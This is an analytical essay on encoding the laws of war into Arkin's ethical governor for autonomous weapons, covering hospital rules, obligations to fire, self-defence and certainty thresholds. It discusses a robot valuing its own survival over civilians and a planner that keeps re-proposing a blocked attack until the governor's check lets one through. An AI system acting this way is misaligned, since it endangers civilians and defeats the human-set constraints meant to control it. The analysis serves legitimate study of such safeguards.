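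The scene resembles a real case from Afghanistan in July 2006. According to CBS News, NBC News claimed that US Army officers had wanted to fire missiles from a Predator drone at Taliban fighters in a cemetery, but that rules of engagement barring attacks on cemeteries had stopped them. The US military confirmed that it had considered an attack. It said that the group was probably burying insurgents killed earlier that day, and that it had decided not to strike "at that specific location and time". On that account the restriction came from commanders' orders. The prototype reached the same result, but for a reason not found in treaty law, and its explanation to the operator would have been wrong. A commander who reads that the law forbids a strike, when only an order does, may see no point in asking whoever issued the order to change it.

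### Hospitals

The prototype's hospital rule quotes Article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention almost word for word. Under that article, civilian hospitals "may in no circumstances be the object of attack", and the parties to a conflict must respect and protect them at all times. A rule based on that sentence alone would have no exceptions.

Article 19 adds one. A hospital loses its protection if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy that fall outside its humanitarian duties. Even then the protection ends only after the attacker has given due warning, with a reasonable time limit in all appropriate cases, and the other side has ignored it. The rule for a direct attack on a hospital then becomes:

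There is a building y such that Hospital(y) AND AttackDirectedAt(y) AND NOT (HarmfulUse(y) AND WarningGiven(y) AND WarningIgnored(y))

Each new statement takes work to supply. "HarmfulUse" cannot simply mean that there are armed men or weapons in the building, because Article 19 excludes wounded soldiers under treatment and small arms that staff have taken from them and not yet handed over. A camera image of rifles stacked beside the entrance is therefore not enough to establish harmful use. "WarningIgnored" depends on when the warning was given and when its deadline passes. The governor recomputes its evidence for each proposal, so it has to get both times from a stored log. If the log is lost, "WarningGiven" should become false, which restores the protection.

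The exception matters more for the accuracy of the record than for the robot's usefulness. Few commanders would want a machine to decide that a hospital has lost its protection, and a designer could deliberately keep the ban without the exception. The record should then have one entry for the law and another for the stricter order.

When an attack on another target incidentally damages a hospital, most lawyers assess the damage under the rules on proportionality and precautions, though some read the duty to "respect and protect" hospitals more strictly. Article 18 recommends building hospitals as far as possible from military targets, so its drafters expected that the two would sometimes be close together.

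The team published the hospital rule's legal text but not its logical form, though the prototype's behaviour gives a good idea of the test. In another scenario, a convoy stood close to a hospital. The governor did not reject the attack for that reason, but it did reject any release position from which the bomb's structural damage would reach the hospital. The rule is therefore stricter than its legal text, because it forbids incidental damage as well as attacks. This is a better test than the landmark rule's test of proximity, because it takes account of the weapon.

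The hospital rule covers only the building. By the prototype's figures, a GBU-12 damages structures within 500 feet and can injure civilians within 2,000. A bomb that landed 1,000 feet from a hospital would therefore leave the building undamaged but could injure its patients. The rule would not block that bomb, so the patients' safety would depend entirely on the later estimate of civilian harm. To protect patients, the rule needs a test that refers to them.

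### The sign convention and other encoding faults

The 2007 and 2009 versions give opposite meanings to "true". In 2007 a forbidding constraint is true when the robot upholds it, so the governor needs all of them to be true:

c<sub>1</sub> AND c<sub>2</sub> AND … AND c<sub>n</sub>

In 2009 a prohibition is true when the proposed shot would violate it, so the governor needs all of them to be false:

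NOT (v<sub>1</sub> OR v<sub>2</sub> OR … OR v<sub>n</sub>)

If each v is the negation of the matching c, the two lines are equivalent, and either convention works if used consistently. The conventions are easy to mix up because, in the 2009 algorithm, the set of prohibitions is "satisfied" when every member is false, while the set of obligations is "satisfied" when at least one member is true.

If an engineer copied a landmark rule written in the 2007 style into a 2009 governor, the governor would block shots away from any landmark, where the rule is true, and allow shots beside a museum, where it is false. Testing one shot of either kind would expose the error, provided that no other rule decided the outcome first.

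When two rules are reversed, each can hide the error in the other. Suppose the hospital rule is also reversed, and a tester proposes an attack beside a museum with no hospital nearby. The reversed museum rule allows the shot, but the reversed hospital rule blocks it because there is no hospital. The shot is blocked, as the tester expected, but for the wrong reason. A tester therefore has to check the reason as well as the result, and also include shots that the governor should allow.

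The same approach exposes most other encoding faults.

| Fault | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped exception | The museum rule ignores a machine-gun post and a commander's waiver | The governor blocks an attack that a lawyer would allow, and operators start switching the rule off |
| Undefined distance | "Near" has no number attached | Two engineers build governors that disagree about the same scene. Moving a target away from the landmark step by step reveals where each one changes its answer |
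| Substituted idea | Nearness stands in for "directed against" | The answer stays the same when the tester swaps a small missile for a large bomb |
| Wrong origin | A commander's cemetery rule carries the label "laws of war" | Firing decisions do not change. The fault appears in the explanation to the operator and in the choice of store |
| Reversed sign | A rule that is true when upheld enters a governor that expects the opposite | The robot holds fire in open country, or gives the wrong reason for a correct refusal |
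| Confused objects | One hospital's loss of protection lifts the ban on attacking another | A scene with two hospitals, only one of which the enemy has misused |
| Borrowed condition | The landmark rule applies only to identified targets | The fault appears when the rule runs without the earlier identification check |
| Mismatched names | The rule refers to "CulturalLandmark" and the map software writes "Museum" | The prohibition never becomes true, however close the target comes |

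Software can find mismatched names by comparing two lists of words. Finding dropped exceptions and wrong origins takes a lawyer who compares the logical form with the legal text, because a well-formed formula can still be a poor reading of the treaty.

### Are legal terms too open to encode?

A more general objection is that careful encoding cannot solve the problem, because many legal terms, such as "feasible", "excessive" and "harmful to the enemy", depend on judgment in each case and have no fixed boundary that an engineer could copy.

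*Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) examines transcripts of US personnel talking to one another during the Uruzgan incident, a 2010 attack in Afghanistan in which US helicopters fired on vehicles carrying civilians. Holder describes legal compliance as something the personnel achieved together in conversation. They had decided that a strike was operationally desirable, and worked to make sure it would count as justifiable within the rules.

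If that is how people apply the law, a statement such as "TargetDiscriminated" leaves out most of the legal judgment. Someone or something must first decide who the people in the vehicles are and how much doubt is acceptable. Putting the result into a formula moves those decisions to the perception software and the people who configure it.

The same case also gives Arkin some support. A crew that wants to strike can persuade itself to read a rule loosely, whereas a stored formula stays the same however much anyone wants the attack. This advantage holds only if the inputs don't depend on the people who want to fire. If the crew can enter that the occupants are fighters, the formula's output will reflect what they already believed.

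Arkin's reply to the general objection was that the robot does not have to work out what is right. In his view, states and commanders have already done that, and the robot only has to apply rules that are much clearer than the ethics of everyday life. His survey suggests that many people share this intuition. According to his final report to the Army, the more concrete a standard was, the more willing respondents were to apply it to both soldiers and robots. The laws of war ranked first and "additional moral standards" last. The survey did not cover whether those laws could be programmed.

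The reply is convincing for some rules. The prototype's ban on attacking outside the mission boundaries can be encoded with a map and a position, and almost nothing is lost. A ban on attacking a marked hospital is nearly as clear, as long as people decide when the exception applies. A written rule helps very little with terms such as "excessive", because the text leaves the decision to whoever applies it. Arkin's argument shows that the robot need not invent its own morality, but the robot must still interpret the law or depend on someone who does.

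A designer can reduce the problem by encoding only the clear cases of an open term and leaving the rest to a person. A rule about landmarks might count a distance under 300 feet as near and one over 2,000 feet as not near, and leave anything in between to the operator. This helps less when the middle band is wide. For mission boundaries, the band is only as wide as the error in the robot's position, but for "excessive" it would cover nearly every attack that puts civilians at risk.

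## Requiring a positive reason to fire: military necessity as an obligation

The landmark and hospital rules can only block a shot. To fire, even on a lawful target, Arkin's governor also requires an obligation, which is a mission rule that calls for the attack. The 2009 prototype's example is the rule "Enemy convoys must be engaged". In the simulation, a drone flew a fixed route with authority to attack targets including gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks.

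### Why Arkin asked for more than permission

In his 2007 report, Arkin argued that the laws of war disable lethal force and the rules of engagement enable it, so a robot may fire only if the laws of war permit it and the rules of engagement instruct it to. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan repeated the argument almost word for word in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (2009), including its conclusion: "Permissibility alone is inadequate." They admitted that permissibility might conceivably be enough, but chose to require more. The requirement is therefore a design decision that neither law nor logic demands. Arkin defended it on the grounds that it restrains the use of force, lets the robot's rules be extended gradually, and makes clear who is responsible.

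The argument from restraint is strong because the law of war permits far more killing than most commanders want. Between states at war, enemy soldiers other than medics and chaplains are generally lawful targets even when they are asleep, eating lunch or driving away from the front. Human soldiers leave many of these people alone because they are tired, short of ammunition, busy with something else or unwilling to shoot a man who poses no threat. A robot has no such restraint unless someone builds it in. The prototype's drone controller always proposed an attack, so with prohibitions alone the drone would have struck every lawful target it could hit without excessive civilian harm.

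Obligations also let a designer start small, since a robot with no obligations on its list cannot fire. An army could begin with one rule, for tanks in a single uninhabited valley, test the robot on that, and add a rule for convoys a year later. A governor that relied on prohibitions alone would need a complete list before its first use. However, since only one obligation has to be met, each added rule can allow more shots but never fewer. An army that keeps adding rules and never deletes any will end up with something close to a robot governed by prohibitions alone.

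In discussing responsibility, Arkin and colleagues called obligations the "sole justification" for lethal force. If a robot attacks a convoy, investigators can look up the obligation that required the attack and identify the officer who wrote it, the person who translated it into machine-readable form, and the operator who had to accept it before launch.

The team compared this with three ways of keeping armed drones accountable that J. Klein described in a 2003 article for the *Air & Space Power Journal*. Commanders can designate an area where a drone may release weapons after identifying a target and obtaining authority. They can send it to a target they have already identified and clear it to fire on arrival, or let it operate while a supervisor stands ready to stop it. Under the Georgia Tech design, the approved area is one constraint among several. People must also name the classes of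 target in advance, and the robot must confirm during the mission that its target belongs to one of them.

The resulting record shows who wanted an attack, but it helps much less when the robot misidentifies its target. If the robot mistakes a wedding party's cars for an enemy convoy, the convoy rule leads investigators to an officer who did not intend to attack the wedding party.

### Three uses of one phrase

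The team used the phrase "military necessity" for three different parts of the design.

| Where it appears | Form | Who supplies it | What the robot works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The condition for running the checks at all ("military necessity exists") | True or false | People, when they authorise the mission | Nothing |
| The obligations | A list of conditions, at least one of which must hold | Whoever writes the mission's rules of engagement | Whether the target fits a condition |
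| The target's priority | A number from 1 to 5 | People, before the mission | Nothing, though it uses the number to look up how much civilian harm to tolerate |

The 2009 design describes no component that calculates whether military necessity exists. According to Arkin and colleagues, the explanations an operator reads before launch must show that necessity is present and how it is established, so people make that finding. The priority was also set in planning. The team knew of no high-priority targets in the simulated area, so it gave small enemy groups there a 2. The scale has no units, and the account of the simulation calls this value "relatively low" in one place and "moderate" in another.

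The robot therefore never judges necessity. It recognises a convoy and finds a rule that mentions convoys, but whether destroying this convoy would help to win anything was decided earlier. This division of labour is sensible because the decision depends on the commander's plans and the enemy's intentions, which a drone's sensors cannot detect, but the decision may be hours old when the robot acts on it.

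### What necessity means in law

Article 14 of the Lieber Code, instructions issued to the Union army in 1863, defines military necessity as covering measures that are lawful and "indispensable for securing the ends of the war." According to the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, first published in 2015, the principle "justifies the use of all measures needed to defeat the enemy" quickly and efficiently, provided the law of war does not prohibit them. Both texts permit force within limits but do not require anyone to attack, so an army that lets every enemy convoy pass has not violated the principle.

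In the governor, the duty to attack comes entirely from the commander. Arkin and colleagues obscured this when they wrote that an action should be "obligatory in the context of the mission (military necessity)". A commander can order an attack that achieves nothing, and the order would still satisfy the robot's requirement for an obligation.

Article 52(2) of the first Additional Protocol turns part of the principle into a test for objects. A building or vehicle is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An enemy army's ammunition truck will nearly always meet both conditions. A civilian lorry hired to carry ammunition meets them while it is loaded, but may not on the empty drive home.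 The rule "Enemy convoys must be engaged" includes neither condition. It substitutes the label "enemy convoy" for the first and the commander's earlier judgment for the second. This works tolerably well for tanks but badly for anything that becomes a target only through its use.

Lawyers also disagree about whether necessity restrains an attacker beyond what the specific rules say. Suppose soldiers find an enemy sentry asleep and alone, and could take him prisoner at no risk to themselves. In its 2009 *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that force against a lawful target must not exceed what is actually necessary for a legitimate military purpose. On that view, the soldiers should capture the sentry rather than kill him. W. Hays Parks, a former Pentagon specialist in the law of war, rejected this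 part of the guidance in 2010 as legally incorrect. The law professor Ryan Goodman defended a limited duty to capture in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (2013).

The published governor has no rule for the sleeping sentry, since it calls for friendly forces to take a prisoner only when the target has surrendered or is wounded. Because the robot needs an obligation to fire, a designer can avoid the legal dispute by including no rule that calls for attacks on lone sentries. The robot then leaves the sentry alone, whichever lawyers are right. A mission rule such as "enemy soldiers must be engaged" would make the robot act on Parks's view, possibly without anyone having decided to adopt it.

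### Reading "may" as "must"

Rules of engagement often grant permission. They tell a pilot that he may attack convoys in a certain area and leave him to decide about the one in front of him. Arkin wrote in 2007 that he had deliberately read such permissive measures as the "stronger" obligated. Obligation is stronger in an exact sense, because in standard deontic logic whatever is obligatory is also permitted, while much that is permitted is not obligatory:

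O(p) implies P(p), but P(p) does not imply O(p)

Treating military necessity as an obligation rather than a permission removes a choice that the robot has no good way of making. A pilot who may attack can consider his fuel, the rest of his mission and whether the target is worth a missile. A robot with the same permission would need a further rule for choosing. If the officer who writes the rules has to specify which convoys the robot must attack, the choice is made by someone who knows the mission's purpose.

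But the governor doesn't need anything as strong as an obligation. In *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished weak permission, where no rule forbids an act, from strong permission, where a rule expressly allows it. The prohibition checks establish weak permission. The design also requires strong permission, but an entry labelled "authorisation" would supply that as well as one labelled "obligation", because the program would evaluate the same condition and reach the same verdict. Arkin came close to this reading in his 2017 chapter for UNODA, where he wrote that an obligation "derived from a human commander" had to be present before the governor permitted an attack.

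Encoding a permission as an obligation can also distort the commander's order. A commander who signs "may engage convoys" expects subordinates to pass up pointless attacks. If an engineer encodes this as "convoys must be engaged", the order no longer allows that discretion, and the commander may not notice.

### A broad and a narrow obligation

The wording of an obligation determines how much restraint it adds. Imagine that a brigade is crossing a river by a bridge and needs until six in the morning to finish. Its commander sends an armed drone to keep enemy reinforcements away from the bridge. One officer drafts a broad obligation, modelled on the prototype's:

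TargetIsEnemyConvoy

Another drafts a narrow one:

TargetIsEnemyConvoy AND TargetHeadingForBridge AND TimeBefore0600

At four o'clock the drone finds five enemy army trucks inside the kill zone, driving away from the bridge towards their own rear. No civilians are nearby. The law allows an attack, because soldiers who retreat without surrendering remain lawful targets. The US Defense Department took this position after coalition aircraft attacked Iraqi columns leaving Kuwait in February 1991, describing enemy forces in its 1992 report on the war as open to attack "whether advancing, retreating, or standing still".

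The governor permits the attack on the five trucks under the broad obligation, which is satisfied, and blocks it under the narrow one, which is not. The next table adds three other targets, all lawful, inside the kill zone and away from civilians.

| Target at 04:00 | Prohibitions only | Broad obligation | Narrow obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy heading for the bridge | Allows | Allows | Allows |
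| Convoy retreating from the bridge | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| Convoy halted for repairs | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| Lone enemy motorcyclist | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |

The broad obligation protects only targets outside the class it names, so for convoys it has the same effect as no obligation requirement. A commander who writes a class-wide rule for each of several kinds of target will remove most of the restraint that Arkin wanted the requirement to provide. The priority can weaken restraint further, because the prototype gave small enemy groups in the mission area the same number. A retreating convoy would therefore justify as much civilian harm as an advancing one.

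A broad rule also cancels any narrow rule for the same class. Call the two conditions B and N. Whenever N is true, B is true as well, so

N OR B = B

If staff load the narrow rule but forget to remove a broad one from the previous mission, the drone will attack the retreating trucks, even though the narrow rule appears to prevent it. Software can catch this before launch by checking whether any obligation follows from another, which is a quick calculation in propositional logic.

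The broad condition also stays true if the two sides agree to a ceasefire while the drone is in the air, because the trucks are still an enemy convoy. Someone then has to recall the drone, withdraw its authority or switch off the rule, which is impossible if the radio link has failed. The narrow rule expires at six o'clock without any message.

Narrow rules have drawbacks too. The drone has to determine which way the trucks are heading, and an enemy who guessed the rule could approach by a road that first leads away from the bridge. Still, direction, place and time are much easier to measure than a person's legal status, and a mistaken refusal isn't final, because the governor checks again with fresh evidence at the next proposal. Some commanders would also want the retreating trucks destroyed, since the same soldiers could return to fight the following week. They can write a rule for that,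 and their decision will be on record.

### Self-defence

Soldiers who kill civilians often plead self-defence, as a justification or an excuse. Arkin and colleagues argued that a robot needs no such plea and should value civilian lives above its own continued existence. They conceded that a real system is not guaranteed to follow this priority, but held that an ethical one must. The robot may still cause incidental civilian deaths during a mission, within the limits of proportionality, but self-preservation cannot justify any of them.

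The governor needs no special code for this policy, because the robot cannot fire to protect itself unless an obligation calls for attacks on whoever threatens it. A designer should expect pressure to add such an obligation, because armed drones are expensive and commanders do not want the enemy to capture their weapons and software. But a rule such as "TargetIsThreateningRobot" would undo the strongest ground for Arkin's hypothesis that robots could behave better than soldiers, which is that a robot can wait while it is unsure. The rule's most likely victims would be civilians who walked up to a robot out of curiosity. Letting the robot disable itself or erase its data would meet much of the military concern without requiring it to fire.

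Defending other people is different. Arkin and colleagues left open the possibility that a robot would act to protect soldiers under attack, but the design does not provide for this automatically. If the bridge drone sees gunmen on foot ambush a friendly patrol, the governor blocks the shot that would save the patrol, because the drone's only obligation concerns convoys. A rule about defending soldiers would not help if the ambush took place outside the kill zone, because the prohibition on attacks outside the mission boundaries would still block the shot.

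The 2009 design makes this omission easy because its long-term memory holds only prohibitions. One of the most important standing rules for US forces is that commanders always retain the "inherent right and obligation" to defend their units. Because that rule is a reason to use force, it cannot be stored there, and staff would have to load it again for each mission.

A workable obligation might require the robot to fire when the target is shooting at friendly forces, and include an exception to the mission boundaries. The condition should depend on an act that sensors can observe, such as incoming fire. US rules also allow soldiers to respond to hostile intent, meaning the threat of an imminent attack. But even soldiers make fatal mistakes when judging intent, and an obligation based on it could require the robot to fire on anyone who ran towards a patrol.

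### Whether an obligation can push a robot to fire

The governor starts its checks only when the behavioural controller proposes an attack, so a true obligation does not by itself make the governor fire. If the controller proposes nothing, the convoys drive past.

Some of the team's wording suggests that the governor can require the robot to fire. Arkin and colleagues wrote that obligations determine "where and when the agent must exercise lethal force". Their table of the governor's outputs lists "System is obligated to fire" for the case in which the governor permits a shot and nobody intervenes, but the entry beside it is only "can fire". "Can fire" is accurate, because the output only unlocks the weapon.

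An obligation is still an order, and the team gave an "unequivocal yes" to whether a robot may refuse an unethical order. In the survey Arkin reported to the Army, 59% of respondents would have let an autonomous robot refuse unethical orders. The governor refuses such orders by letting any true prohibition override every obligation.

The software around the governor can still push the robot toward firing. The 2009 design describes the whole task as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which the robot must satisfy its obligations without ever violating the prohibitions. Taken literally, this means the program searches for attacks that would satisfy the obligations. The published algorithm only filters what the controller proposes. But when the governor blocks a shot, it notifies the robot's planning system, and an engineer might build a planner that counts every unmet obligation as a failure.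 That planner would keep moving the drone and proposing the attack again until the governor allowed it.

Repetition is dangerous because every check makes mistakes. Suppose that the governor has a 1% chance of wrongly passing a given unlawful attack, and that its errors are independent from one attempt to the next. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.39

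or about two in five. Real errors would not be fully independent, since the same camera would often repeat the same mistake, but a planner that changes the angle and distance each time makes them more so. A designer can limit the number of attempts on one target and have a person review the case after that. The planner should also treat a blocked attack as an acceptable end to the encounter, with no penalty for the convoy that got away.

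Operators may feel a similar pressure. When an operator stops a permitted shot, the design shows which obligations he is "neglecting". The stop can take effect at once, without waiting for an explanation, but an operator who has read this message several times may hesitate the next time. "You have stopped an authorised attack" would give him the same information without suggesting that he has failed in a duty.

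## Setting how certain the robot must be about its target

An obligation such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged" takes effect only once the robot has concluded that the vehicles below it are an enemy convoy. Cameras and radar can rarely establish this beyond doubt, so someone has to decide in advance how good the evidence must be before the governor treats the identification as a fact.

### The certainty measure and the threshold

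In Arkin's design, the perception system gives each object a label and a confidence in that label, written as the pair (class, λ). Before each mission, people set a threshold τ for every relevant class. If a drone reports (enemy truck, 0.97) and τ for enemy trucks is 0.95, the governor accepts the truck as identified and goes on to its other checks. Those checks don't use λ, so they treat a truck identified at 0.951 the same as one identified at 0.999.

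In the 2007 report, the robot may use force if its certainty is above τ and the other rules allow it. Just below τ, it investigates, for example by flying lower or looking from another side. Well below τ, it disengages. A designer who adopts this rule also needs a second threshold, below which investigating is no longer worthwhile.

The 2009 report gives no value for τ. It describes the method for weighing evidence as "yet to be determined" but probably probabilistic, and assumes that accurate discrimination with known uncertainty will eventually become possible. Because the simulated drone had the correct labels from the start, τ never prevented a shot in either published scenario. The prototype shows where a threshold fits in the software, but not how to choose its value.

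### Base rates

Using the recognition software's test accuracy as λ seriously overstates the robot's certainty where lawful targets are rare. Suppose that a drone observes 2,000 groups of people, of which 5%, or 100, are combatants, and that its software classifies each kind correctly 95% of the time. It flags 95 of the 100 combatant groups. It also flags 5% of the 1,900 civilian groups, another 95, so half of the flagged groups are civilians. With λ entered as 0.95 for every flag and τ set at 0.90, the robot would clear all 190 groups for attack.

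The same software does much better where there are few civilians.

| Combatants among the 2,000 groups | Combatant groups flagged | Civilian groups flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| 5% | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 20% | 380 | 80 | 83% |
| 50% | 950 | 50 | 95% |

Bayes' theorem puts this in a form that a program can use. It works with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

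odds after a flag = odds before × (chance of a flag if combatant ÷ chance of a flag if civilian)

The ratio in brackets is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. If 5% of groups are combatants, the odds start at 1 to 19, and one flag raises them to 1 to 1, or 50%. A second, independent flag raises them to 19 to 1, or 95%. A third raises them to 361 to 1, or 99.7%.

This arithmetic supports the 2007 rule's middle response, because a robot can reach the required certainty by looking again. But the looks have to be independent, and three frames from one camera at one angle are not. The robot must also count any look that gives evidence against attacking, which divides the odds by 19. The governor recomputes its evidence for each proposal, so unless an engineer makes it store earlier results, the robot could attack after one favourable look even though two earlier looks had led to refusals.

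A high base rate creates the opposite danger. Suppose planners assume that 99.9% of the people in a kill zone are combatants, or odds of 999 to 1. If the software then labels one of them a civilian, the odds fall only to about 53 to 1. The calculated chance that he is a combatant is still 98%, so with τ at 0.95 the robot could fire on him despite the label. Anderson (2010) reports in the magazine article *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* that Arkin had a friend whose unit in Vietnam fired at anything that moved in free-fire zones. Arkin was convinced that robots could do better, but with this base rate they would treat the kill zone as a free-fire zone. A designer can avoid that by letting the base rate lower λ but never raise it above what the evidence about the individual target supports.

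### Deriving a threshold from the stakes

One way to choose τ is to compare the harm of a wrong killing with the value of a correct engagement. Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, V the value of a correct engagement and H the harm of killing civilians by mistake. On average, firing is better than doing nothing when

pV > (1 − p)H, which means p > H/(H + V)

If a wrong killing counts 19 times as much as a correct engagement, the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. A ratio of 4 gives 0.80 and a ratio of 99 gives 0.99. The formula is useful mainly because it shows how heavily a given threshold weighs wrong killings against correct engagements. An officer who picks 0.80 because it sounds high has implicitly accepted that four correct engagements make up for one mistaken killing.

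In his final report to the Army, Arkin wrote that survey respondents saw saving soldiers' lives as the clearest benefit of military robots and the risk to civilian lives as the main concern. These are close to V and H, but the survey summary doesn't give their relative weight, and no sensor can measure it.

The formula compares firing only with doing nothing, whereas a robot can often look again. Suppose that a second look would settle the target's identity, at a 10% risk that the target escapes meanwhile. Waiting is then worth 0.9pV, and firing at once is better only when

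pV − (1 − p)H > 0.9pV, which means p > H/(H + 0.1V)

With H at 19 times V, the threshold rises from 0.95 to about 0.995. The 2007 rule is too permissive because it lets the robot use force as soon as λ passes τ, even when another look would have almost no downside. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol supports the stricter approach by requiring attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives.

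The formula also lowers the threshold as the target becomes more valuable. If V is ten times larger, the ratio falls from 19 to 1.9 and the threshold falls to about 0.66, so a commander could bomb a house on a two-in-three chance that an enemy general was inside. Some military lawyers accept that a target's importance affects how much doubt is reasonable, but the protocol's rule on doubt has no such exception. It is safer to fix τ for each class, as Arkin proposed, and use the formula only to check that τ is not too low.

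### Calibration

All this arithmetic assumes that λ is a real probability. Recognition software usually produces a score between 0 and 1, but a score of 0.95 need not mean that the label is right 95% of the time. A system whose scores do have this meaning is calibrated. In symbols, for every value x,

P(label is correct | λ = x) = x

Suppose testers collect 200 sightings that scored about 0.95. If 190 of the labels are correct, the system is calibrated at that level. If only 160 are correct, the real probability is 0.80, and a τ of 0.95 protects civilians no better than a τ of 0.80 would with calibrated scores. The commander believes he is weighting a wrong killing 19 times as heavily as a correct engagement, but the robot behaves as if the weight were 4.

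Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the accurate image classifiers of the time were often badly overconfident in this way. They also found a simple fix called temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose the number using examples the network did not see in training.

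The correction works only when conditions resemble those examples. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers on images with increasing blur, noise and other distortion. Calibration worsened as the distortion grew, even after temperature scaling. Smoke, snow and camouflage could also worsen a drone's calibration, and an enemy has reason to create conditions that the testers did not include.

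A change in the mix of people also breaks calibration, even when every image is clear. If testers calibrate the software where half the groups are combatants, a flagged group has a 95% chance of being combatants. In a town where only 5% of groups are combatants, that chance falls to 50%. An engineer can correct the score by multiplying its odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones, which here gives odds of 19 × (1/19) ÷ 1 = 1, or 50%. But this requires the town's base rate, and in an insurgency an army is unlikely to know how many fighters are in a town.

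### Which way the threshold should point

A single high threshold for every class would be dangerous. Suppose a drone finds an enemy truck beside a large building, and the perception system reports a 30% chance that the building is a hospital. If τ for hospitals is 0.95, the software records "the target is near a hospital" as false, so the governor does not apply the hospital rule and ignores a 30% chance of bombing a hospital.

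Facts that license fire need a high threshold, whereas facts that forbid it need a low one. If q is the probability that the building is a hospital, and the same values of H and V apply, holding fire is better when

qH > (1 − q)V, which means q > V/(H + V)

With H at 19 times V, the threshold is 0.05, so the robot should hold fire at 30% and even at 6%. The 2009 design can accommodate this because τ varies by class, but the report does not discuss which way τ should vary, which depends on the role a fact plays in the rules.

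| Fact | Effect if true | Certainty needed to accept it | What the robot assumes when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicles are an enemy convoy | Licenses fire | High | They are not |
| The target is inside the kill zone | Licenses fire | High | It is outside |
| The building is a hospital | Forbids fire | Low | It is a hospital |
| The soldier is wounded or has surrendered | Forbids fire | Low | He is out of the fight |
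| The hospital has lost its protection | Lifts a prohibition | High | It is still protected |

*Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Arkin, 2014), a presentation to a defence industry audience, includes a case that shows why the fourth row matters. In a partial transcript of a US Apache helicopter attack, a speaker believed to be the pilot reports that a man is wounded, and another voice orders him to fire. The crew knew the man was wounded and ignored it. A governor with a low threshold for classifying someone as wounded would have blocked the shot, but only if its sensors had detected the man's injury. Arkin's slides list the recognition of wounded and surrendering soldiers among the open research questions.

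Doubts about separate facts also accumulate. Suppose that a bomb would damage ten buildings, each with a 4% chance of being a clinic. None of them reaches the 5% threshold, but if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is a clinic is

1 − 0.96<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.34

The same happens with facts that permit the robot to fire. If it is 96% sure of a target's identity, 96% sure of its location and 96% sure that it is still fighting, each figure passes a 95% threshold, but the chance that all three are true is only about 88%. Where a rule depends on several facts, the threshold should apply to their combined probability.

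Low thresholds for protected places will block many lawful shots in a town, where almost any large building might be a clinic. The best remedy is better information, such as a current list of medical sites, because raising the threshold would allow more shots without making the robot any better at recognising clinics.

### The legal rule on doubt

The law contains the same asymmetry. Under Article 50(1) of the first Additional Protocol, attackers must presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Article 52(3) sets a similar rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using one for military action, attackers must presume that it is not.

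Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. If the slightest doubt counted, almost no attack would be lawful, and states do not interpret the rule that way. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule on persons applied only where substantial doubt remained after an assessment of the available information, and that it did not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The second qualification matters little for a robot operating alone, because the commander has no troops to protect when only a machine is at risk.

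The United States has not ratified the protocol, and early editions of its *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law presumes civilian status. A July 2023 revision instead requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless available information indicates that they are military objectives. This brings the American position much closer to the protocol's and fits a governor that withholds fire by default, but the new wording contains no percentage either.

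Armies usually express certainty in words. In 2003, US rules of engagement in Iraq required "reasonable certainty" that a target was a legitimate military one. President Obama's 2013 policy on strikes outside areas of active hostilities required "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure non-combatants.

Many lawyers resist turning such phrases into numbers. In its 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities, the International Committee of the Red Cross held that the required certainty depends on what an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, including the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm an error would cause. On this view, no single figure could suit both a sentry who sees a car racing towards his checkpoint and a drone crew that has been watching a house for a week.

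Setting τ separately for each mission only partly answers this objection, because commanders often rely on evidence that nobody can calibrate. A commander may trust an informer, for example, without being able to give a probability that testers could check.

Still, a program needs a numerical threshold, τ, to apply "reasonable certainty". If nobody chooses τ openly, an engineer will choose it while deciding which score makes the software assign a label. It is better for a commander and a lawyer to approve the figure and treat it as a minimum, so that a person can still refuse an attack that meets it. Meeting the threshold should never count as proof that an attack is lawful.

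A threshold is also easy to move under pressure. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to belong to armed groups. According to these officers, the number of people marked as targets depended on where commanders set the threshold, and a sample check had found the system right about 90% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify suspected fighters and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, lowering the threshold exposed many more people to attack without any change in the evidence about them.

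### Whether sensors can detect what makes someone a target

A well-chosen threshold is useless if the sensors miss what makes a target lawful. In a war between armies, this is often something visible, such as a uniform or a tank. In an insurgency, it is usually conduct, because civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that robots lacked the sensing to separate combatants from civilians, and that the law did not define a civilian precisely enough to program. Even with good sensors, he argued, they would lack the common sense to understand a situation. *Losing Humanity*, a Human Rights Watch report also published in 2012, described a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier.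 A person might recognise the game and her fear, while a robot might detect two armed individuals and someone running towards it.

Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, used Arkin's governor to make the related point that where fighters wear no uniforms, even humans find it extremely hard to make the classification that has to come before any coded rule.

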